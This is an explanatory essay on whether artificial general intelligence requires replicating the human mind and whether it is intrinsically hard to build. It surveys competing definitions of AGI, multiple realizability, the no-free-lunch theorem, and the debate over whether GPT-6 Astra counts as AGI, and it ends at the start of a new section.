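# Does artificial general intelligence require replicating the human mind, and is it intrinsically hard to build?

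## The argument from the human mind and its two premises

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with broad competence across many kinds of task. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which does only the job it was built for. A chess program, for example, cannot solve algebra problems. People can do both, and connect them with everything else they know. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person who plays a game of chess, works out why the opponent has left the room in anger, and later draws on the episode when writing a novel. It adds that cognitive scientists and AI researchers have generally thought this range is what makes human thinking so hard to explain, model and replicate on a computer.

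Some people who expect AGI to come late, or never, reason from that observation. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. An AGI must match the generality of the human mind.
2. The human mind is the only known solution to the problem of general intelligence.
3. Nobody can easily replicate the human mind.
4. So AGI will be hard to build.

Their opponents reply that general intelligence depends on what a system can do, so a machine doesn't need to think like a person to have it.

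The personal blog post *Artificial General Intelligence Seems Unlikely* (2019) gives a typical popular version of the argument. The blogger thinks the greatest obstacle to AGI is how poorly science understands human general intelligence, and infers that people cannot build what they do not understand. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin had already answered this in the 1970s, saying, "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, quotes the remark against a much more careful version of the same argument.

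Line 1 asks for less than it seems to. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in a definition that appears in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), wants "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". On that wording an AGI has to be about as good as people at a great many things, and its inner workings do not matter. (Definitions vary a good deal, and not everyone accepts people as the standard: according to *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), human cognition is "not general in any meaningful way".)

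### From "only known" to "only possible"

Line 2 is a fact about the evidence so far. A single case proves that general intelligence is possible, but it doesn't show which features of the case matter. The human brain weighs 1.3 to 1.5 kilograms (*Thinking Beyond Tokens*, 2025), but nobody supposes that an AGI must weigh the same. Someone who thinks that an AGI must have neurons, limited working memory or a childhood needs to explain why that feature is necessary.

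In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing described the same kind of mistake in people's views of machines. They had seen thousands of machines, each useless outside its narrow purpose, and concluded that all machines must be like that. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. His warning applies at least as well to conclusions about intelligence drawn from a single species.

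So the argument is incomplete. To reach line 4, its defenders have to add a *necessity premise*, that nothing can be generally intelligent without replicating the structure or processes of the human mind. Line 3 then becomes the *difficulty premise*, that such replication is impossible, infeasible or very slow. The conclusion follows from the two premises together. Rapaport compares the argument without the necessity premise to a proof that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

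Line 2 still has some force without that addition. An engineer who knows of one solution but cannot copy it has to look for another and may not find one. That is a good reason to be uncertain about when AGI will arrive, but a much weaker reason to be confident that it is far off.

### What replicating a mind could mean

In his paper, Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell them apart. One of his sample questions is to add 34957 and 70764. The hidden player pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621. The correct total is 105721, and forgetting to carry the 1 from the tens column into the hundreds produces this error.

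Suppose an engineer wants to replicate the person who does this sum. The undertaking could mean any of three things.

- **Abilities.** A pocket calculator returns 105721 at once. It does what the person does, and does it better.
- **Processes.** A program could add the columns from right to left, hold each carry in a small and unreliable memory, take longer over sums with many carries, and now and then answer 105621. It would go about the sum as a person does, though nothing in it need resemble a neuron.
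- **Structure.** A simulation could model the neurons and connections in the person's brain, in enough detail that an answer comes out because the simulated brain does what the real one does. Researchers call the full version of this project whole brain emulation.

The calculator is *human-level* at addition, and beyond, because that term concerns only how well a system performs. The program with the leaky memory is *human-like* because it works, and errs, as people do. A good enough copy of the mind's structure should also reproduce its processes and abilities, provided that the mind depends on nothing beyond what the copy includes. The reverse does not hold, because a system can match a human ability using a different process, so studying a calculator won't show how people carry digits when they add.

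Other writers draw similar distinctions. Rapaport says that one agent *simulates* another's behaviour if it computes the same function by any method, and *emulates* it if it also uses the same method, perhaps down to the same data structures. He treats these as ends of a spectrum. *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes "structural AGI", which would replicate the brain's structure or an equivalent architecture, from "functional AGI", which would replicate the brain's functions across a wide range of tasks and seems more attainable. The survey *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025) separates AGI from consciousness, using "AGI" for broad cognitive ability alone and "Strong AI" for machines with real mental states and experiences.

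The word "replicate" in line 3 can refer to the mind's abilities, structure or processes, and much of the argument's appeal comes from switching between these meanings. If it refers to abilities, the necessity claim is true almost by definition for anyone who measures AGI against people, but "replicating the mind is hard" then just means "AGI is hard", which is what the argument was supposed to establish. If it refers to structure, the difficulty is easy to believe, since nobody has yet emulated a human brain, but the argument lacks a reason to think that an AGI needs that structure. Processes are a middle case, because it is at least arguable that some abilities, such as learning a new skill from a few examples, depend on working somewhat as people work.

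The pioneers of AI treated these projects as separate. Turing asked whether machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". He called this a very strong objection to his imitation game, since such a machine might think and still lose, but it didn't trouble him because a machine that played well would settle the matter anyway. He also guessed that a good player would need much less than a whole brain. Estimates at the time put the brain's storage at between 10^10 and 10^15 binary digits, and he would have been surprised if the game took more than 10^9.

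Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped to found AI, gave the field two goals in *Why Should Machines Learn?* (1983), in a passage that van Rooij and colleagues quote. One is "getting computers to be smart", so that they can do things in people's place. The other is using computers to simulate human beings "so that we can find out how humans work". A calculator serves the first goal. A program that forgets to carry, as people sometimes do, is useless as an adding machine but could serve the second goal very well.

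### Multiple realizability

*Multiple realizability* is the thesis that different mechanisms can produce the same ability or mental state, as when a calculator and a person both add. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro explain it with timepieces in the Blog of the APA's *On Multiple Realization* (2017). A watch is anything that keeps time, whether it uses a circuit or moving hands. The thesis is that minds are like watches in this respect and unlike water, which can only be H2O. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* uses the example of pain, which might correspond to one type of physical state in a human and another in a Martian or a robot.

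Computer science made the idea familiar. Endicott's *Multiple Realizability* traces it to Turing's remarks on the entirely mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned in the nineteenth century. Brains and modern computers both run on electricity, and people were inclined to think this similarity was significant. Turing thought it was superficial, because Babbage's machine could in theory have carried out the same computations without electricity.

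Polger and Shapiro themselves doubt the thesis as a general truth about minds. They object that its defenders never said how different two mechanisms must be, and how similar their results, to count as realizing the same thing. An hourglass is not enough like a watch to qualify, while two analogue watches whose minute hands differ slightly in length are too similar. On their account, two types of thing are multiple realizers when one scheme of classification groups them together and another separates them, the features that separate them contribute to the job they share, and the difference between them exceeds the ordinary variation within the kind.

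Adding passes this test. A person and a calculator count as the same kind of thing in arithmetic but not in anatomy. Their neurons and circuits produce the answers, and these differ far more than one person's brain differs from another's. But adding is an easy case. Polger and Shapiro also considered AI more broadly, along with brain plasticity and convergent evolution, and found that such evidence often falls well short of passing the test. They concluded that some psychological capacities are identical with particular neural processes and others are not.

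Multiple realizability shows that when people do something one way, it doesn't follow in general that this is the only way. This doesn't refute the necessity premise for AGI, because general intelligence may not be like timekeeping in this respect. The calculator example can't settle the question, since a calculator has one ability and the puzzle about people is how they come to have so many.

### Three strengths of "hard"

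The difficulty premise is just as ambiguous. "Hard to replicate" may mean impossible in principle, possible but infeasible, or merely slow and expensive.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make the strongest claim, that AGI is "not merely distant or difficult" but impossible. They are materialists, and their argument rests on the limits of mathematical models. Computers run algorithms, which implement models, but the human organism in its surroundings is a complex system that mathematics can model only partially. They argue that no amount of computing power will therefore reproduce what it does. They add that human behaviour has no fixed statistical distribution from which to draw adequate training data, so good results in training do not guarantee good results afterwards.

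Rapaport, replying to Landgrebe and Smith's earlier book, which makes the same argument, separates two meanings of "cannot". It can mean that we have no mathematical method for modelling complex systems today, or that no such method exists. He says Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but support it with evidence for the first. They compare their result to the proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt, but they supply no proof of that type. Their case that mathematics will not produce the needed revolution relies on the authority of the physicists Feynman and Heisenberg. Their argument about training data, which was already in the book, has a similar gap, because a system without a guarantee of success may still succeed, just as people manage daily life without one.

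Van Rooij and colleagues defend the middle-strength claim. They accept that thinking may be a form of computation, so a machine with a human-like mind is possible in principle. But they claim to have proved that building one by machine learning is *intractable*, meaning that the resources required grow too fast with the size of the problem for anyone to do it. They describe this as "possible in principle but provably infeasible".

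The mildest view comes from the AGI researchers Cassio Pennachin and Ben Goertzel (2007), whom Rapaport quotes. They argue that AGI is unlike perpetual motion, which well-established physical laws strongly imply is impossible. They say that no known science forbids AGI and that building it is "merely an engineering problem", though a very difficult one.

The conclusion can be no stronger than its premise. Line 3 contains the word "easily", so it supports only the mild reading. On that reading, even a sound version of the argument shows only that AGI will take time and money. Concluding that AGI will never be built, or even that it won't be built this century, would require an estimate of how much of each it will take.

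### Four positions

A person can accept or reject each premise separately, so there are four possible positions. Landgrebe and Smith accept both. In the book that Rapaport reviews, they state the necessity premise as the claim that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to create a software emulation of the human neurocognitive system. Rapaport objects that they treat the brain, the neurocognitive system and intelligence as one thing, when AI researchers are trying to find out whether intelligence needs a brain. Part of their case doesn't depend on this premise, because they also argue that any artificial agent, human-like or not, would have to cope with an environment generated by complex systems.

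It is harder to find someone who thinks that an AGI must copy the human mind and that building one is manageable. The nearest example may be *Creating Intelligence* (2026), which contains a proposed path to AGI that keeps its processes consistent with the known biology of the brain. The proposal comes with an admission that "we know very little about the brain at a computational level". It is a weak example because it uses the brain as a constraint on design without ruling out every other design. It still shows how the necessity premise and optimism can go together, because if an AGI has to work like a brain, then the brain is also a working example to learn from.

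Rapaport denies that AGI requires replicating the human mind, so the difficulty of replicating it matters less to his case. He allows that present mathematics may be unable to emulate a whole brain, but holds that AGI never aimed to do so. In his view, people's abilities vary widely, and a machine only has to fall somewhere within the human range. One of his section mottoes is a remark that a colleague overheard from John McCarthy, another founder of the field: "I don't care about biology. I care about intelligence."

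Simon comes closest to rejecting both premises. His two goals imply that a smart machine need not be a simulated person. After a quarter of a century simulating human thinking on computers, he also told Staples (1983), in *Computer Intelligence*, that he saw "no discernible limits" to what people could program computers to do. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has expressed similar optimism more recently. *Generative AI in Heritage Practice* (2025) quotes him as saying that "we are now confident we know how to build AGI". Because he was talking about AGI rather than copying minds, we cannot tell from this remark what he thinks of the difficulty premise.

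Altman is confident about systems that nobody designed as copies of a brain. Their developers begin with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of mostly human-made data, usually by guessing the next piece of a text and being adjusted after each error. A model trained on enough worked sums gets better at predicting that 105721 follows "34957 + 70764 =". Then comes *reinforcement learning*, in which the developers reward successful behaviour and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. A correct total earns the reward whether or not the model carried the 1 as a person would. So although the model first learns mostly from what people have produced, reinforcement learning can lead it to methods that no person uses.

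Neither technique requires the necessity premise, but that does not make AGI easy. Roitblat (2025) argues that current and foreseeable generative models cannot reach AGI because of what he calls anthropogenic debt, meaning that people supply the well-structured problems, the architecture and the training data, and leave the model only simple computations to perform. He was writing about the systems of early 2025, and how much people still have to supply changes from one generation of models to the next. His objection does not depend on whether the models resemble a brain. The intractability proof of van Rooij and colleagues is also independent of the necessity premise as stated here, because it allows the machine to use any algorithm, including ones that depart from human cognition, as long as its behaviour is sufficiently like ours.

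## Human-like, human-level and general: what counts as AGI

The argument from the human mind starts from the claim that an AGI must match the mind's generality. How much that demands depends on the definition of AGI, which researchers disagree about. Some define it by what a system can do, others by how well it learns, and one group checks machines against a list of human mental abilities. Hardly anyone defines it by resemblance to a brain. A system can meet one definition and fall far short of another, and people who say that AGI is far off, or already here, often mean different things by the term.

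### What a system can do

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that such a system must both be good at many kinds of work and do them without a person directing every step. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd restates the definition in terms of hiring, so that a system counts as AGI if employers would rather take it on than a person for almost any job.

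That decision doesn't depend on how the system works, but the definition is hard to check. "Most" might mean most jobs, most tasks or most of the wage bill, and which work is valuable changes with the economy. The computer scientists Judah Goldfeder and Yann LeCun and two colleagues argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that the definition is impossible to assess, because the set of tasks to test keeps growing. Profit alone is an even worse measure. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and object that the iPhone can generate billions too.

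*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed a finer scale. It rates separately how many kinds of task a system can do and how well it does them. Performance is measured against people who have the relevant skill, so a translation program is compared with translators, not with people who speak one language. Across a wide range of non-physical tasks, a general system is "emerging" if it is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better, "competent" if it matches the median skilled adult, "expert" at the 90th percentile and "virtuoso" at the 99th. The top level is for a system that outperforms everyone. The tasks must include metacognitive ones, such as learning a new skill or judging how far to trust one's own answer. Todd notes that the paper's 2025 update still put the best systems at "emerging".

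The percentiles are less exact than they look, because a machine's rank depends on which tools the people it is compared with may use. As a reader of Todd's essay objected, a mathematician is far better with pencil and paper than without, and better still with software.

Morris and colleagues also argue that a definition of AGI should focus on capabilities, not processes. They accept that an AGI therefore need not think or understand as people do, and need not be conscious. But this principle is only about what the term means. If human-like processes were the only way to get such a wide range of capabilities, the necessity premise would still be true, even though the definition doesn't require an AGI to be human-like.

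### How well it learns

A developer can raise a system's performance on a known task by training it on that task, which shows little about how it would cope with a new one. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter tried to capture the broader ability in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). In words, intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In symbols:

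Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a card game, which answers each action with a new observation and reward. E contains every environment that a computer program could generate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1.
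- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ. It is small for simple environments and large for complicated ones.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π) is the total, the agent's universal intelligence.

An environment with a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1024. An agent that collects the full reward in the simple environment and nothing in the complicated one earns 0.125. An agent that collects half the reward in the simple one and all of it in the complicated one earns about 0.0635. Failing in a simple environment therefore lowers the score much more than failing in a complicated one, though E contains far more complicated environments.

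The formula measures learning because the agent does not know which environment it is in and has to find out by acting and watching what happens. The formula does not refer to humans, and it leaves out the agent's inner workings because V depends only on what the agent does.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for every environment. K also depends on the choice of programming language. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a poor choice can make even an agent designed to be optimal behave very badly, and concluded that intelligence on this measure is "entirely subjective".

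In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. Roughly, this is the skill the system reaches, multiplied by the difficulty of the generalization (how far the tasks differ from what it has practised) and divided by the sum of its built-in knowledge and experience. If one program reaches a given standard at a new board game after 50 games and another reaches it after 50 million, Chollet would call the first far more intelligent. A program whose developers wrote in the winning strategy would score close to zero, however well it played.

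Models trained on a large part of the internet fare poorly by this standard. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, quotes the AI researcher Joscha Bach, who thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and learn better from far less reading.

### The human mind as the yardstick

Hendrycks and colleagues count an AI as AGI if it has at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. They use people as the standard because people are the only existing example of general intelligence, which is line 2 of the argument from the human mind. Their conclusion is much milder than that argument's, since they take from people only the list of abilities to test and don't require anyone to copy a brain.

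The list of abilities comes from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built by giving people many mental tests and finding which scores rise and fall together. If people who remember word lists well also tend to remember stories well, but are no better than others at rotating shapes in their heads, the tests probably draw on separate abilities for memory and spatial reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the theory into ten broad abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the total score, and graded two OpenAI models.

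| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

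Both models scored zero for storage, meaning that a user could not show either one a film one weekend and ask about its plot the next. People grade the models by hand from written task descriptions, so another grader might arrive at different totals. In August 2026 the project's website still gave scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5, which later models have long since overtaken.

Hendrycks and colleagues admit that the total can mislead. An AI that scored 90 per cent overall but zero for storage would have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes a similar objection, that averaging lets strengths hide weaknesses. The result depends heavily on how one combines the ten scores. Adding them gives GPT-5 57 per cent, but their geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, is zero because one of the scores is zero.

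Psychologists already had a measure called general intelligence, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds it surprising that AI researchers have debated the subject largely without reference to it. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and the *g factor* is the statistical name for what the scores have in common. But it describes how people differ from one another. GPT-5 gets full marks in mathematics and has no memory of yesterday, a combination that does not occur among healthy adults. The pattern found in people therefore gives little reason to expect that a machine good at one thing will be good at the rest. Chollet, quoted in Yampolskiy's *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), adds that intelligence tests contain only tasks that people can do, so they cannot show how people would fare at anything else.

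Hendrycks and colleagues come closer than the others to requiring a human-like mind. They object to "capability contortions", in which developers use a model's strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a user can paste a whole codebase into a model's context window (the text it can take in at one time) because the model has no lasting memory, or a developer can connect the model to a search engine because its own recall is unreliable. Their objection is partly about performance, since these workarounds are expensive and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. But they also want to know whether a system has the underlying abilities that people have.

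Suppose a model kept perfect notes, read them every morning, and could then answer every question about last weekend's film. A grader who looked only at the answers would give it the points for storage. A grader who withheld them because the model was only reading its notes would be requiring human-like memory, and would need to explain why a person who relies on a diary doesn't lose points too.

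### A chess program, a lookup table and a bat

All of these definitions clearly exclude chess programs. *Levels of AGI* classes the strongest chess engines as superhuman but narrow.

A bundle of narrow programs is harder to classify. Yampolskiy suggested in 2020 that an agent combining every ability machines already had would outperform any individual person, on average, across all problems. Such an agent might count as AGI if the definition is a long list of tasks. By Chollet's definition it has almost no intelligence, because its makers built in all its skills and it doesn't learn new ones.

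The philosopher Ned Block took the idea to its limit in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that could pass an hour-long typed conversation test like Turing's by looking everything up. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation of that length. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge types again, it finds one that begins with all three lines so far, and so on. One stored conversation opens with 34957 + 70764 and continues with 105621, so the machine could even reproduce the forgotten carry without doing any addition.

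Block thought it obvious that this machine had the intelligence of a toaster. It doesn't work anything out, and any good sense in its answers comes from the people who wrote the entries. He concluded that intelligence depends on the kind of processing that produces behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. If he is right, no definition based only on capabilities can fully account for intelligence. Legg and Hutter's formula would not exclude a lookup table, since an agent that looked up the best action every time would collect the same rewards as one that worked it out.

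The usual reply is that nobody could build such a lookup table. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so there are about 2^1000, or 10^301, sensible conversations of just 1,000 characters. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Any real system that can converse so flexibly must therefore produce its replies from something vastly smaller than a table, by exploiting regularities in language and in the world. For an engineer, a wide enough range of good behaviour is strong evidence that a system is processing information instead of retrieving stored replies.

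Block knew that the table was impossible to build. He replied that he was asking what intelligence is, and that the answer shouldn't depend on how much storage the universe allows. That is fair, but it gives the necessity premise little support. A capability definition can exclude the table by limiting a system's storage or, as Chollet does, by dividing its skill by its built-in knowledge. Either condition constrains how the system works, but many designs unlike the human mind would meet it.

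A model trained on a test's questions, or on close copies of them, may answer from memory, like a small lookup table. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording the questions to see whether the score drops. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* compares such shortcuts to the horse Clever Hans, who seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unspoken cues. It also warns of the opposite error, in which a test-taker does badly only because the procedure is unfamiliar.

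A bat navigates and catches insects in the dark by listening for echoes, which hardly any person can do. This ability doesn't count under OpenAI's definition. It also wouldn't raise the bat's auditory processing score on the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, which cover speech, rhythm and music. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, the bat would get credit in every environment where it collects a reward. Leaving out this ability seems reasonable if AGI means a machine that can take over what people do, but arbitrary if it means general intelligence.

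### Are people general?

LeCun thinks the comparison with people has misled everyone. He says "human intelligence is nowhere near general" and that people believe otherwise because they cannot imagine tasks beyond their comprehension.

LeCun supports this with a thought experiment. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut the nerve in infancy and inserted a device that reconnected the fibres in a random but fixed order. The brain would receive exactly the same information, with every point in the picture moved to a new place. LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, whereas a completely general learner would do equally well with either arrangement.

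Nobody has tried this, so the only evidence is his judgement, but his reasoning is sound. Connections in the visual cortex are mostly local, which in effect builds in the assumption that neighbouring fibres carry neighbouring parts of the scene. Some simple neural networks lack this assumption, so they learn scrambled pictures exactly as well as ordinary ones, but its absence also makes them rather poor at ordinary ones.

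An *inductive bias* is an assumption that makes a learner prefer some generalizations to others. The *no-free-lunch theorem* shows why every useful learner needs one. Suppose a learner has studied some examples and must now predict two unseen cases, each either yes or no. The table gives the number of correct predictions for two ways of guessing.

| The truth | Guess "yes, yes" | Guess "yes, no" |
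|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 2 | 1 |
| yes, no | 1 | 2 |
| no, yes | 1 | 0 |
| no, no | 0 | 1 |
| **Average** | **1** | **1** |

The other two guesses also average one right out of two. Earlier examples don't help, because for every way the world could continue the pattern in them there is another in which the pattern breaks, and both get equal weight in the theorem. David Wolpert proved in 1996 that, averaged over all possible problems, no learning method beats any other, or even a coin toss. He and William Macready proved a version for search and optimization in 1997.

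The results change when some possibilities are more likely than others. Suppose all the examples so far were yes, and runs like this usually continue, so "yes, yes" has a probability of 0.7 and the other three possibilities have 0.1 each. Guessing yes twice then gets 1.6 right on average, while guessing no twice gets 0.4. A learner that expects runs to continue does well here, but would do badly in a world where they tended to stop.

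Human biases show up in experiments too. People are good at sketching a short route that visits every city on a map. They are much worse at finding the longest route, and do worse than one of the simplest possible rules, always going next to the farthest city. Chollet uses this example, which Yampolskiy quotes, along with people's inability to handle four dimensions or multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads, and concludes that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense".

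In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He wrote that brains are "extremely general" and, like a Turing machine (Turing's idealized computer), can learn anything computable if they have enough time, memory and data. Elon Musk agreed. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that brains never have enough time, memory or attention to handle more than a tiny fraction of the possible problems, and that "we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots".

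Much of this dispute is about the word "general". Hassabis is describing what a person could do with unlimited resources, and LeCun what people can do with the resources they have. Both claims could be true, but LeCun's matters more to the argument from the human mind. If people are specialists in a very wide field, the human mind is one solution to the problems people face, rather than the known solution to some general problem of intelligence. A machine could be better or worse than people at these problems while being good at quite different ones.

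Goldfeder and colleagues go further and use the no-free-lunch theorem against any definition that covers everything computable, including Legg and Hutter's. Their argument is too broad, because the theorem gives equal weight to every possible pattern, and most of these are noise. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments, which is an inductive bias, so some agents do score higher than others. Chollet makes a similar point about the universe, whose physical laws make some problems much more common than others.

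Yampolskiy makes the opposite mistake. He thinks the theorem would not apply to an AI that could choose among many algorithms, but the rule for choosing is itself a method, so the theorem covers it.

All this gives the necessity premise a little support. A machine that does what people do in the human world needs biases that suit that world, and human biases evidently do. But the theorem doesn't imply that only human biases suit it.

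Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, meaning a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks beyond human ability. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. They expect such systems to be specialists, since an AI with limited resources that folds both proteins and laundry is unlikely to fold proteins better than one dedicated to that task. Their emphasis on speed of learning is close to Chollet's and likewise avoids the need for a complete list of tasks. But "any task humans can do" is at least as broad as the definitions they reject as not really general, and exceeding people at all of those tasks is a higher standard than most definitions set. They also leave open what counts as useful.

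### The claim that AGI already exists

Some people think AGI has existed for years. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued this in a 2023 essay, because language models could already do things they hadn't been directly trained to do. Musser explains that generality and skill are independent, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general although they could barely put a sentence together. On this view, the definition of AGI doesn't require human-level skill.

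In a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues define general intelligence as "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities", and they use clear examples of intelligent beings to judge how much is sufficient. Breadth means ability across fields such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance within them. Because no person is perfect or excels at everything, they do not require this of a machine, and they conclude that current language models have general intelligence.

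Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, objects that the reasoning is circular. Engineers train language models to produce the kind of text that thinking people produce, so the text is poor evidence that the models think. He argues that a model that passes the bar exam behaves as if it knows the law, but saying that it does know the law requires inferring a human-like process.

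The objection is strong against anyone who judges a machine by how human its conversation sounds. It is weaker for tasks where answers can be checked without relying on a reader's impression. Salvaggio concedes this for software, because code either runs or doesn't, and a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. He still has doubts about work such as consoling a lonely person, where he thinks the presence of someone who understands is part of the job.

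The philosopher Edward Feser replied to the commentary in the essay *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*. According to Briggs, in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, Feser thinks the commentary's definition of intelligence is inadequate. Feser's earlier paper, *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (2013), suggests what he would require instead.

The philosopher Saul Kripke invented an operation called "quaddition", which gives the same results as addition except that the answer is 5 whenever either number is 57 or more. A calculator that has only handled smaller numbers might be adding or quadding. Its wiring doesn't settle which, because a machine wired to give the sum of 60 and 70 could be a working adding machine or a faulty quadding machine. Feser argues that physical facts never determine which function a machine computes. Since a person who adds is definitely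 adding, he concludes that thinking cannot be a purely physical process and that no computer thinks.

Kripke's puzzle, however, was originally about people. Nothing in a person's past behaviour or brain seems to determine that she meant addition either, and if so, the puzzle counts no more against the calculator than against her. Feser answers that it is self-defeating to deny that thoughts have a definite meaning, because the denial is itself a thought. No test of ability could settle his disagreement with Chen and colleagues, because if he is right, a machine might master every task anyone could set and still lack intelligence in his sense. His view therefore gives no reason to change forecasts of what machines will be able to do.

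### One system, several verdicts

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, called it the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". A week after the launch, the AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man had named a definition or a test.

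The AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. These tests include Turing's imitation game, making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen (suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak), and doing the jobs people are paid for. Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed another, listing ten very different tasks and agreeing that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The society had imitation game results only from earlier GPT models.

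It also separated Astra's achievements from those of other systems. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to a famous open mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped check it.

The society concluded that the published evidence does not yet establish that Astra is AGI. *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, a later analysis in Diario TI, cautions that a lack of tests for an ability doesn't show that Astra lacks it. The evidence compares with the definitions above as follows.

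| Definition | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: an open-ended range of tasks, at any level of skill | Passes, as the chatbots of 2023 did |
| Chen and colleagues: breadth and depth comparable to people's | Passes, if the weaker models of early 2026 did |
| *Levels of AGI*: median skilled adult over a wide range of tasks | Unclear; the 2025 update put earlier models at "emerging" |
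| OpenAI's charter: autonomous, and better than people at most valuable work | Not shown; 59.3 per cent on a test of realistic office tasks and 41.4 per cent on one of automating workflows |
| Chollet: efficiency at learning new skills | Strong on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 (62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on test conditions), but only after a vast amount of training |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: ten human abilities | Unknown; the paper scored only GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are older models |
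| Legg and Hutter: reward over all computable environments | Nobody can calculate it exactly |

In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, AI researcher Toby Walsh doubts that a single test could ever settle whether a system counts as AGI, because the word "general" probably rules that out.

Definitions of AGI can differ even when they share a label. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* classes Astra as an early "competent AGI", on the grounds that it can learn, collaborate and build tools. Diario TI reports that Forrester's analysts concede that the learning lasts only for a single session and the collaboration is still unreliable. In *Levels of AGI*, "competent" means matching the median skilled adult across a wide range of tasks. Forrester uses it for a system that acts effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, which is much less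 than OpenAI's own charter requires.

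## Whether general intelligence requires a mind like ours

Philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued, for several reasons, that only a human-like mind could be generally intelligent. Most of these arguments start with something that people do easily and the machines of the time did badly, such as noticing what matters in a situation or finding a new use for an old object. Even if an AGI must be able to do these things, a further argument is needed to show that it must do them the way people do.

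### Noticing what matters

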